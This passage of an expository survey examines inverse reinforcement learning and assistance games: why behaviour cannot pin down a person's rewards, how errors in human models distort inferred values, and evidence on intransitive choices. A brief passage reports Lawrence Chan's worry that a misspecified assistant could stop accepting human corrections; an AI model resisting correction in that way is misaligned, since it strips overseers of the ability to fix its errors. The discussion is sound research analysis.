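If researchers know what people want, they can also infer what people believe. Economists studying professional tennis assumed that servers want only to win the game. With some restrictions on the form of the servers' beliefs, the economists estimated how likely servers thought they were to win after serving in each direction. They argue that the servers played below their best because these beliefs were distorted.

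Such methods can predict well. Rawat and Rust cite field experiments in which economists fitted models to the control group and accurately predicted how the treatment group would change its behaviour. Some predictions are also the same under every reward that fits the data, so an assistant may not always need to know which reward is right. But nearly all of this work assumes that people are rational given their beliefs. Rawat and Rust say there has been relatively little research on people who are not, or on whether a poor choice comes from false beliefs or an inability to optimise.

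### Every reward fits every behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann drop the assumption that people are rational. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her planner, a function that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her reasoning, habits and biases. A pair is compatible with her if p(R) is the policy she follows.

They also grant the assistant perfect knowledge of this policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise. It has nothing left to learn from watching her, in any number of environments. Even so, her policy rules out no reward function. The proof takes three lines:

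1. Take any policy π and any reward function R.
2. Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.
3. Then p(R) = π, so the pair is compatible.

Consider a person who always takes cake over fruit. At least three pairs explain this:

| Her planner | Her rewards | What the assistant should order |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the highest reward | Cake 1, fruit 0 | Cake |
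| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lowest reward | Cake −1, fruit 0 | Fruit |
| Habit: takes cake whatever the rewards are | Cake 0, fruit 0 | Either |

Asking her doesn't settle the matter, because her answers are part of her policy too. An anti-rational person who hated cake might also say that she loves it. The Boltzmann formula allows the same reversal if β can be negative. A person with β = −2 who values cake at −1 and fruit at 0 chooses cake with probability 0.88, just as in the original food-ordering example. An unknown sign is therefore a more serious problem than an unknown scale, which is mostly harmless.

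Without further assumptions, the assistant can't limit the possible damage either. Let R be a reward function with the largest possible gap, M, between the best and worst policies. If the assistant's policy falls short of the best by *x* under R, it falls short by M − *x* under −R, where the best and worst policies change places. At least one of these shortfalls is M/2 or more. Both R and −R are compatible with everything the person does, so for any policy, there is a compatible reward function under which the assistant falls short by at least half the largest possible amount.

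### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists also have many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out an anti-rational cake-eater, even though the idea seems contrived.

They measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of it. A program that produces a compatible pair needs only a short extra instruction to apply the planner to the reward function and get the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a program that already has the policy needs only a few more instructions to build any of the three explanations in the table. For the rational one, it defines a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else, and a planner that always takes the action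 with the highest immediate reward. These "degenerate" pairs are therefore close to the simplest possible, although they contain no information about what the person wants.

A similar argument applies to the true pair, whatever it is. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

so the reversed pair predicts exactly the same behaviour, and describing it takes little more than two extra minus signs. Every sensible account of a person's goals and biases thus has a counterpart of about the same complexity in which all her goals are reversed.

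Both results depend on the programming language, because someone could invent one in which the single character "0" stands for the true pair and every other pair takes a million characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by proving both results only for "reasonable" languages, in which the operations they use are short. They also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the three pairs in the table, but a mixture that uses one of them in some situations and another in the rest can take their place.

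Their remaining claim, that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, is a conjecture, for which they give several reasons. A true account of a person would have to specify the exact size of her biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for various goods, with a larger effect for chocolate than for wine. The account would also need answers to questions about rationality on which people differ. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer goals from behaviour without finding one.

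This is the weakest part of the argument. The reasons show that the true pair is complicated, but a person's behaviour is complicated too. That behaviour comes from a brain that seems to have goals and to look for ways to reach them, so the shortest program that reproduces it might contain a planner and a reward much like the true ones. The true pair would then be about as simple as the degenerate pairs.

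The reversed pair would still be a rival. If a prior halves a pair's probability for each extra bit of program, a ten-bit difference gives odds of about a thousand to one, so a small difference in complexity could decide between the two pairs. But which pair is shorter may depend on whether the programming language expresses maximising or minimising more briefly, which is not evidence of what anyone wants.

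### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an assistant needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. No amount of observation can supply these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is.

An assistance game already makes such an assumption in its human model. Boltzmann rationality with a positive β excludes the anti-rational cake-eater. It also excludes the habitual one, because it predicts that an indifferent person will choose at random. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out assistance games, but it does show that the assistant can't fully test its human model by watching people. Their behaviour can refute a model that predicts badly, but if a model predicts well, another model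 with different utilities would have predicted the same behaviour, so the observations can't confirm it.

Nearly everyone would say that a chess player who overlooks a checkmate didn't want to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so they conclude that people who agree about one another's mistakes must share normative assumptions. The forum post *preferences as an instinctive stance* describes this as a stance that people take towards others to find out what they want, which is different from trying to predict them.

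If people share such assumptions, designers could try to give them to a machine. This looks promising for obvious mistakes like the missed checkmate. In other cases, people agree less. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles where many people's choices conflict with standard decision theory. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of survey questions affects what people say about their own values.

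### Learning biases where the goal is known

Another reply is to learn people's biases from tasks where their goals are obvious, then apply that knowledge to other tasks. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this idea on twelve simulated people in small mazes where some squares gave rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others looked only a few steps ahead, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the risk of slipping onto a bad square. Half of the twelve also made random errors.

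The researchers trained a neural network as the planner and used it to infer rewards from behaviour. In one version, they trained it on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards. In another, they had no known rewards, so they started with a network that imitated a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the inferred rewards together. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an optimal agent would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards, averaged over the demonstrators.

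| How the network got its planner | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from perfect rationality | 86.4% |
| Learned, with no such start | 2.6% |

Learning the biases worked better on average than assuming either standard model. But the neural network planned imprecisely. When the demonstrator was perfectly rational, using an exact model of the planner led to 98.1% of the maximum reward, while using the network that had learned from known rewards led to 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this imprecision outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

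The last row illustrates the theorem. The network that started with no assumption about rationality was the best at predicting what the demonstrators would do in new mazes. For the perfectly rational demonstrator, it predicted 72% of moves correctly, and no other version reached 64%. Yet the rewards it inferred were almost useless, so anyone who chose among these systems by their predictions would have picked the one that was worst at inferring rewards.

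The approach also makes normative assumptions. The designers have to know what people want in the training tasks. They can reasonably assume that professional tennis players want to win, but a father playing chess with his daughter may be trying to lose. They must also assume that people plan the same way in different tasks. Shah and colleagues call this assumption very strong, since people probably have different biases in different areas of life.

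### Learning how people think

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell repeats the principle from his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a machine's ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour. To account for human irrationality, the book turns to the scientific study of how people think. A machine that knew how the human mind turns wants into actions, including where the process goes wrong, could infer the wants from the actions.

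Armstrong and Mindermann's proof concerns behaviour alone, so it doesn't rule out using more than behaviour to infer what a person wants. An appendix to their paper gives an example where this works. Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a full house. Only four tens can beat her, and that hand is very unlikely, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens. The call is consistent with both motives, even though their reward functions are exact negatives of each other.

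If Alice were a computer program, one could read her code to tell which of two versions she is. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The code would show what she wants, provided that its labels mean what they appear to mean. Brains don't have labels, so somebody has to decide which patterns of activity count as wanting something, which as believing something and which as making a mistake.

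Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked Armstrong on a forum whether a complete and perfect model of the brain would help. He guessed that we would also need a function to turn a snapshot of the model into beliefs, preferences and biases. That seems right, but this function might be easier to find than a rule that works from behaviour alone. Habit and deliberate choice may look different in the brain even when both lead a person to eat the same slice of cake. Knowledge of the brain could therefore let us rule out many planners that we could not rule out by observing behaviour, and we would have fewer questions to settle with normative assumptions.

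### Has the problem only moved up a level?

Assistance games were meant to spare designers from having to write down human preferences correctly at the first attempt. Astral Codex Ten objects that designers still have to write down the rules for working out those preferences correctly at the first attempt.

Russell answers this charge with his square-root comparison. He says that if replacing a guess with an algorithm didn't count as progress, computer science would never have made any. Yudkowsky agrees that it is progress, but doubts that the right rule is simple enough to write in twenty lines of code. He adds that a machine with a wrong rule will pursue whatever that rule produces, and that people aren't protected just because the rule is about them.

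Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem reveals a gap in Russell's comparison. Mathematicians can prove a square-root algorithm correct because they can define a square root without mentioning the algorithm. Proving that a rule finds people's true preferences would require a similarly independent definition of which compatible pair is the true one. Behaviour cannot provide that definition, so the proof would be no more reliable than its normative assumptions.

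However, the experiments by Shah and colleagues suggest that a simple assumption can help a great deal. Starting by assuming that people are good at getting what they want raised the network's result from 2.6% to 86.4%. The assumption was close to the truth for most of the simulated demonstrators, who had biases but could navigate a maze competently.

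## What goes wrong when the model of human behaviour is slightly wrong

Designers of a real assistant will also have to use assumptions that are only roughly true, because decades of research in psychology and economics have not produced an exact model of how people choose. The human model will therefore be partly wrong even if the right utility is among the hypotheses. It matters a lot whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred utility, and researchers have proved theorems that support each answer.

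### Cake at the front of the counter

Suppose an assistant again gives even odds to "values pleasure" and "values health", and assumes that β = 2. The woman it watches values health. Her café puts the cake in front of its customers, and there even people who value health take cake 70% of the time, while people who value pleasure take it 90% of the time. The Boltzmann formula predicts 12% for those who value health and 88% for those who value pleasure.

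She makes ten choices and takes cake seven times. For the Boltzmann assistant, the four extra cakes multiply the odds in favour of pleasure by e⁸, or about 2,981, which gives pleasure a probability of 0.9997. An assistant that knew how people behave in this café would multiply the same odds by

(0.9 / 0.7)⁷ × (0.1 / 0.3)³ ≈ 0.215

and so give health a probability of 0.82. Cake is weak evidence here because nearly everyone takes it. Fruit is strong evidence, since people who value health choose it three times as often as people who value pleasure.

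More data makes the mistake worse. The table shows how the odds develop if she goes on taking cake 70% of the time.

| Choices | Boltzmann assistant's odds for pleasure | Correct odds for health |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,981 to 1 | 4.6 to 1 |
| 40 | 79 trillion to 1 | 467 to 1 |
| 100 | 5.5 × 10³⁴ to 1 | 4.7 million to 1 |

Unlike in the bakery example, the right hypothesis was available from the start. But under the Boltzmann formula it predicts her choices worse than the wrong one does, and the assistant comes to believe whichever hypothesis predicts best. Changing β wouldn't help, because with any positive β the assistant treats any share of cakes above 50% as evidence for pleasure, when in this café only a share above 81% should count.

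The error also removes the assistant's reason to ask. After ten choices, a truthful answer would raise the expected value of the order by 0.18 under the correct model, well above the 0.05 lost by interrupting her, but the Boltzmann assistant expects a gain of only 0.0003.

This human model is badly wrong, since it understates by 58 percentage points how often health-minded customers take cake. The theorems concern much smaller errors.

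### When small errors stay small

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask how far an inferred θ can be from the true one when the human model is nearly right. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts. Their learner picks the single θ that makes the recorded behaviour most probable, rather than keeping a belief over many values.

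The paper's first theorem applies to any problem with continuous actions, any human model and any set of recorded actions. It shows that there is always a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, but whose true θ is so far from the inferred one that the squared error is more than half the largest possible.

One of their examples shows how this can happen. A person sets a dial from 0 to 1. She does better with low settings if her θ is near 0 and with high settings if it is near 1. The assistant sees her choose 1 and infers that θ is near 1. But suppose that people with θ near 0 are a billion times as likely as the model predicts to choose a setting within a trillionth of 1. They would still do so less than once in a thousand times, so the model is almost exactly right about them. Yet anyone who knew about this tendency would take a setting of 1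 as strong evidence that θ is near 0.

Nobody is like this, and Hong and colleagues regard such cases as unlikely in practice. Their second theorem excludes them by assuming that behaviour is strongly log-concave in θ. Roughly, as θ varies, the logarithm of each action's probability has a single peak and curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least *c*. Then

average of ‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2 / *c*) × *D*

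where θ̂ is the inferred parameter and *D* is the model's error, averaged over the situations the person actually gets into. A better human model therefore guarantees a better estimate. Because the left side is a square, cutting the model's error to a quarter halves the guaranteed distance.

The assumption often seems natural, since making chocolate more rewarding shouldn't make someone who already prefers it switch to vanilla. But Hong and colleagues also give a simple maze that violates it. Going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so the probability of going up has two peaks.

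For some values of the parameters, the bound is too loose to rule anything out. In the café, let θ be the value of cake minus the value of fruit, between −1 and 1. With β = 2, *c* is at most 0.42 over this range. The model's error for a woman who values health is 0.92, so the upper bound on the squared error is at least 4.4, which is more than the largest possible squared error, 4.

Further results bound the model's error when the person misjudges how the world works or discounts the future differently from what the assistant assumes. For discounting, the bound is

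*D* ≤ 2 · |A| · R_max · |γ̂ − γ| / ((1 − γ̂)(1 − γ))

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, γ is the person's real discount factor and γ̂ the assumed one. This is also proportional to the mistake, but the constant can be enormous. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and an assumed factor of 0.98, a person whose real factor is 0.97 gives a bound of 500. By comparison, a model that gives only a 1% chance to something the person always does has a divergence of 4.6.

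Their experiments were more encouraging than these constants. In small mazes, a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth θ or stop at a nearer point worth 1, and each move had a 30% chance of going astray. Some of the simulated people overestimated their control, so they headed for the goal along dangerous paths. Others were short-sighted and preferred the nearer point. In a spacecraft-landing game, where θ was the position of the landing pad, some underestimated the power they needed and others were still learning to play. In every case, a small error in the human model came with a small error in the estimate of θ.

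Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real people playing the landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate these players and used it as the true human policy. They then built a series of human models, starting with a near-perfect player and mixing in more of the network's behaviour each time. The estimate of the landing pad's position improved steadily along the series.

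This is good evidence that there is no sudden change as a crude model is made more accurate, at least when there is a single number to infer. It is weaker evidence about the models designers will have, because mixing in the true behaviour moves a model straight towards the truth, and a designer who doesn't know the true behaviour can't do that.

### When the ranking of plans can be wrong

An inferred reward function can be numerically close to the true one and still lead to the wrong plan. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a reward function whose values are all close to zero is numerically close to its negative, even though the two rank plans in opposite orders. Doubling all the rewards changes the numbers a lot without changing the ranking. They therefore use a distance that depends on how two reward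 functions rank plans. It is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated.

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023), proves that an assistant that assumes Boltzmann rationality will find the best plan, given enough data, if the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation. The rest of her behaviour can follow any pattern. The café breaks this condition, because the woman takes cake more often than the fruit that would be better for her. An assistant that assumes perfect rationality does not have this tolerance for variation in the rest of her behaviour.

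If the assistant must also rank all the other plans correctly, the only error the Boltzmann model tolerates is a wrong value of β, which affects only the scale of the inferred rewards. But this result assumes that the assistant knows the person's full policy. When it has little data, a wrong β can mislead it. Suppose the woman's real β is 0.5, so that if she values health she takes cake 38% of the time. After seeing her take cake twice, an assistant that assumes β = 2 is 98% sure that she values pleasure, when it should be 73% sure. It will stop asking too soon, although seeing more of her choices would eventually correct it. The result also assumes that β is the same for every choice. If she chooses carefully at work and carelessly at lunch, an assistant with a single β will underestimate how much she cares about lunch.

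The 2024 paper has three harsher results. In the first, Skalse and Abate prove that no model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including Boltzmann rationality, is robust to small perturbations of the observed policy. A woman who slightly prefers one of two plans will follow each about equally often, and so will someone who slightly prefers the other, so a small error is enough to mistake one person for the other. Excluding small reward functions doesn't solve this, because large rewards can cancel out over every plan, like the 9 points for walking to the park, and leave only a slight preference.

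By itself, this result is not very alarming for an assistant that learns one utility function for a person's whole life, since few people are nearly indifferent to everything they do. A small enough error would do little harm under the Boltzmann model if every hypothesis made the choice of plan matter by some minimum amount.

The second result, on discounting, doesn't depend on weak preferences. It concerns potential shaping, whose advances and repayments cancel out only if the discount factor is right. Suppose that whenever a woman on her way home stops at a certain shop, she receives a loan of 0.9*x* points, and at the next step she pays back *x*. If her discount factor is 0.9, the loan is worth

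0.9*x* − 0.9 · *x* = 0

however large *x* is. If her discount factor is really 0.89, the loan is worth 0.01*x*. With *x* = 1,000 that is 10 points, which could outweigh everything else about the journey. An assistant that assumes 0.9 has no way to exclude reward functions with large loans, though for her they would rank the routes quite differently.

Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen with any error in the discount factor, however small, in any environment where actions make a difference. In 2023 they had assumed that a nearly correct factor would give a nearly correct ranking. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so designers will rarely know the factor exactly. The mistake may go unnoticed until somebody corrects the factor or the environment changes.

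The third result concerns the assistant's assumptions about how actions lead to outcomes. Suppose a person on ice who tries to step right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. One reward function gives her 1 point for each move. Another takes away 1 point for moving straight right and gives 2 points for each diagonal. Both average 1 point per step, so she behaves the same way under both. On dry ground, where she always moves straight right, the first gives 1 point and the second gives −1. If the rewards for the other directions differ in the same way, the two functions rank all plans on dry ground in opposite orders.

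An assistant that mistakes the ice for dry ground will infer the same reward function whichever of the two reward functions is true. These two are at distance 1 from each other, so the inferred one must be at least 0.5 from one of them, which is about as bad as learning nothing.

### Why the two papers reach different conclusions

A milder version of the café example shows how much the measure of distance matters. Suppose the woman follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 2, except that the cake's position adds 0.1 to the logarithm of her odds of taking it. The assistant will overestimate the value of cake relative to fruit by 0.05. If the true difference is −1, it infers −0.95 and still orders fruit. If the true difference is −0.02, it infers 0.03 and orders cake. The two errors are equally small by Hong and colleagues' measure, but by Skalse and Abate's the first is 0 and the second is 1,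 the largest possible. The second error loses her only 0.02 per meal, which matters little unless the same mistake guides a great many decisions.

Another difference is that the linear bound concerns an average over the data a person is likely to produce, while Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every possible reward function. A single counterexample defeats such a guarantee, even one as strange as a reward function that involves huge loans or gives higher reward for diagonal steps.

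The papers also start from different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that correct data would single out one θ, which rules out invisible loans. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases, and that Hong and colleagues don't make clear when behaviour is strongly log-concave. They agree that considering a narrower set of reward functions might avoid some of their own results. For example, if only one event carries any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which plans are best.

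Both results can hold for the same assistant at different stages of its design. If the assistant has to find a landing pad, a better human model should improve its estimate. But an assistant that starts from a very broad prior, as Russell recommends, also gives some probability to the strange reward functions. Whether these do harm depends on how much probability they get, and neither paper settles how to choose a prior that makes them unlikely without also excluding the true reward function.

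### Options the person never considered

An assistant can understand how people choose and still be wrong about which options they had. If the café had run out of fruit, the woman would have taken cake whatever she valued, so the assistant should learn nothing about her values from that choice. But if it wrongly believes fruit was available, it will take the choice as evidence that she values pleasure.

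*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all she notices. A cheaper packet with more peanuts is next to it. A robot that assumes she compared the two concludes that she likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

Experiments tested the effects of such errors in simulated mazes containing lava. A simulated person showed the robot the best route she knew, and the robot interpreted her choice using its own list of the routes she could have shown. The table gives the average reward the robot lost by using a wrong list instead of the right one. "Overlapping" means that the right and wrong lists each contained routes missing from the other.

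| Robot's list compared with the person's | Did the person know the best route? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter | Yes | 0.04 |
| Longer | Yes | −0.04 |
| Overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Longer | No | 0.23 |
| Overlapping | No | 2.06 |

Negative figures mean the wrong list happened to help. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the lists turns one case into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is zero if the person would choose the same route from either list and both directions of error are equally likely.

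The results in the last row are much worse, with a loss of 24.7 in one case. Suppose a person knows only two bad routes and shows the robot the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list contains that route and several better ones, but not the route she rejected. The robot infers that she passed over shorter and safer routes because she likes walking through lava, when she was actually trying to avoid it.

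Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list, which makes this worst case less likely. This is reasonable advice, but it wouldn't have helped with the peanuts, where the robot's list was already longer than the shopper's and the robot needed to know what she had noticed. The opposite error is easier to catch, because if the person does something that isn't on the robot's list, the robot can tell that the list is wrong and fall back on a safe default.

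### Whether the person is teaching

A robot can also be wrong about whether the person is teaching it. Freedman and colleagues mention this among related errors. Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan studied it in 2019, contrasting pedagogic people with literal people, who act as if nobody were learning from them.

The block-stacking game of Lazarski and Fisac shows what such a mistake can do. A literal person who wants the tall shape puts their block at the side half the time, while a pedagogic person who wants it never does. The table shows how often the pair build the right shape if neither makes a slip and the person wants the wide shape with probability 0.25.

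| | Robot assumes she is literal | Robot assumes she is teaching |
|---|---|---|
| She is literal | 75% | 62.5% |
| She is teaching | 75% | 100% |

The robot that expects teaching treats a block at the side as proof that the person wants the wide shape, so it misreads half of the people who act literally and want the tall one. The robot that expects literal behaviour always builds the tall shape, so it does equally well whether people teach or act literally. In this game, expecting teaching is the better policy only if more than a third of people teach.

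The table suggests that a robot should rely on people to teach it only to the extent that they actually do, which designers have to find out by observing people.

### Limited foresight and missing information

The theorem about discounting assumes that people discount by the same factor at every step. Psychologists often describe people instead as hyperbolic discounters, for whom a reward *t* steps away is worth 1 / (1 + *kt*) of its immediate value. With *k* = 1, the value falls by a half over the first step, by a third over the second and by a quarter over the third. No single discount factor fits this pattern, so any factor the assistant assumes will be wrong for some delays. Skalse and Abate leave open whether a result like theirs holds for hyperbolic discounters.

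People may also look only a few steps ahead, and further in some situations than in others. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built this into an IRL method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*. The method trains several planners that share one reward function but add up rewards over different numbers of steps, and another network estimates how much weight to give each planner in each situation. They applied it to 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. It correctly predicted 65% of actions on the road and 72% on the highway, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight.

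The inferred rewards changed much less. Across situations and actions, they correlated with the standard method's rewards at about 0.75 on the road and 0.86 on the highway. Two runs of the new method with different random starts correlated with each other at about 0.80 and 0.87, so correcting the model of foresight changed the rewards only slightly more than changing the random start did.

This fits the optimistic view that inferred rewards can be accurate despite a fairly large error in the human model. But nobody knows what the participants wanted, so the two methods may share the same mistake. Better predictions wouldn't show that the inferred rewards are right, because a program that imitated the participants without inferring any reward predicted their actions better than either method.

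The formal assistance game also assumes that the person and the assistant see the same state of the world. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) describe what can happen when they don't, in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the records omit blood pressure, an inverse reinforcement learning method may infer that B is better and that the doctors err a quarter of the time. An assistant that acted on this would give the wrong treatment to every patient with low blood pressure.

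Their method assumes that the experts' choices are nearly optimal and looks for the smallest patient-specific adjustments to the reward that would make them appear so. Large adjustments may mean that important information is missing. In a cancer simulator, the adjustments grew from 0.54 to 1.65 as the researchers hid more of what the simulated doctor could see. With real records of treatment for low blood pressure in intensive care, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning using everything recorded matched 63% of the clinicians' decisions, while the adjusted version matched 89%.

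The method can't show that the information was missing, because large enough adjustments would make any series of decisions look optimal, even a bad one. Benac and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation appeals to those who trust the doctors more than the records. An assistant that always trusted people this much would never recognise a mistake, but if it always trusted its own view of the situation instead, it would see mistakes wherever people knew more than it did.

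### How much room for error?

Lawrence Chan thinks assistance games leave very little room for error. If designers get the prior or the human model wrong, the assistant may behave very badly, and it may also stop accepting corrections just when people most need to make them. He would prefer methods that still work when designers make fairly large mistakes.

Rohin Shah also takes seriously the worry that a slightly wrong human model might lead to a slightly wrong utility function, and that maximising it could be catastrophic if human values are so fragile that getting one part wrong ruins the rest. He agrees that there is even less room for error if people can't switch the assistant off. But he doubts that a small error could easily produce a utility function that permits killing people, because there is so much evidence that people don't want to be killed.

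Someone who discussed this with Shah replied that behaviour may be poor evidence about distant futures. Hardly anyone will spend today writing a computer program that brings about a utopia, even if they would want one, because they don't know how. If an assistant tries to infer how people rank whole futures from what they do today, its conclusions will depend heavily on its assumptions about what they could have done. Shah accepts that a Boltzmann model of people's bodily movements would work badly. He answers that any realistic assistant would also learn from what people say, and they can say outright that a future of slavery would be terrible. The assistant couldn't believe everything it heard, but he finds it plausible that enough work on the human model would lead to acceptable results.

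Skalse and Abate likewise recommend combining IRL with other sources of data. In the café example, suppose the woman says after her ten choices that she would rather eat healthily, and the assistant assumes that such statements are true 95% of the time. Her statement multiplies the odds in favour of health by 19. This lowers the Boltzmann assistant's odds for pleasure from 2,981:1 to about 157:1, so it goes on ordering cake. She would have to say it three times, with the assistant treating each statement as independent evidence, before it considered health the more likely goal. After 40 choices, she would have to say it eleven times. Statements can correct a mistaken reading of behaviour only if the assistant doesn't let many similar choices, all distorted in the same way, outweigh them.

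This problem affects Shah's example less than it affects the cake example. People's words, laws and daily precautions all indicate that they want to stay alive, and a small error in a human model can't easily reverse a preference that affects behaviour so much. His reply is less convincing for things that people seldom choose between or talk about, because there is little evidence about them and it is mostly of one kind. The commenter added that words are vague, and that people can compare possible futures well only if they know the important facts about those futures.

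Shah suggests using advanced AI to help work out a good model of human behaviour while people can still switch the AI off. Designers could then find errors before they have to rely on the assistant's judgement, provided the AI's help is good enough by then and nobody skips this step.

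## Inconsistent choices and people without a utility function

A better human model helps an assistant only if the person has a utility function to infer. A chess player who overlooks a checkmate has a goal but pursues it badly, and she will regret the oversight once someone points it out. But a man may choose flat A over B, B over C and C over A without regretting any of these choices, and then no utility parameter θ describes him. An assistant that assumes one does will still infer a value for θ and act on it.

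Astral Codex Ten objects to assistance games on the grounds that utility functions are a useful fiction for certain economic models, and that a real person may want something under a pleasant name but strongly oppose it under an unpleasant one. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that watching people can't prove they lack a utility function, but experiments can show how far their choices depart from what one would produce.

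### Four conditions for having a utility function

A theorem that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s gives the conditions, or axioms, under which a utility function represents someone's preferences. A utility function represents them if it assigns each outcome a number such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average number.

| Axiom | What it requires | What fails without it |
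|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent. | Some pairs have no ranking, but any two numbers would give them one. |
| Transitivity | If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. | A's number would have to be higher than itself. |
| Independence | If she prefers A to B, she prefers a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B, when the other 90% is the same in both. | Gambles may still have values, but these are not averages of the values of their outcomes. |
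| Continuity | If A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. | One thing can matter infinitely more than another, which a single number can't express. |

An assistance game relies on all four, because the assistant averages numerical rewards whenever it is unsure what will happen. Occasional violations do no harm, because its model of the human allows for random mistakes, but systematic violations can do harm.

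### Choices that go in a circle

The classic evidence against transitivity comes from Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*. He offered Harvard students pairs of gambles from this list:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

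The students saw each chance as a coloured sector on a disc, without numbers. Tversky expected some of them to ignore the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and take the bigger prize, but to choose by the chances when comparing *a* with *e*. He tested 18 students briefly and kept those who seemed to choose this way. Over five weekly sessions, each of these eight students chose 20 times from every pair.

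Six of the eight made circular choices. The first participant took the bigger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring options, yet chose *e* over *a* 85% of the time. A second experiment, in which students chose between college applicants, had similar results. None of them noticed that their choices were circular. One who saw his own record said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but when he heard the rule that would produce such choices, he called it reasonable.

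### How much of this is noise?

Tversky counted a person as preferring one gamble to another if he chose it more than half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober showed in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that this rule can make transitive preferences look cyclic. Their example is a professor who meets a student three days a week, always at whichever of two suggested places is nearer to the room where she has just taught. From nearest to farthest, the three possible places are A, B, C on Monday, B, C, A on Wednesday, and C, A, B on Friday. Over the term she picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time, although her ranking is transitive every day.

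Changing rankings can't produce a stronger circle than this. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the circle's three steps, so the three percentages can't add up to more than 200%.

Regenwetter and colleagues tested whether real choices exceed such limits. Only one of the original eight participants clearly exceeded them, and another was borderline. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Of the 54 sets of choices, only two broke the limits by more than chance would explain, and both came from the same student.

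Other researchers find more intransitivity, partly in the same data. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the original experiment and four replications, with 116 participants in all. They compared several models of how people choose, allowing for noise. For 35% of participants, the evidence favoured a model with circular majority choices, and for 23% it favoured one that violates even the limits on changing rankings. In most of the studies, they could also predict from a person's other choices whether that person's majority choices would be circular. The evidence favoured a circular model for 20 of the 29 people they predicted would be circular, and for only 5 of the 31 others they could check.

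The two analyses can differ, as they do for the first participant. By the test of Regenwetter and colleagues, his departures from a mix of transitive rankings are small enough to arise by chance about a third of the time. Ranyard and colleagues compare the same mix with a model in which he weighs the difference in chances against the difference in prizes, and his choices are over ten thousand times as probable under that model. Testing only whether transitive preferences could explain people's choices will therefore find fewer exceptions to transitivity than testing which explanation is best.

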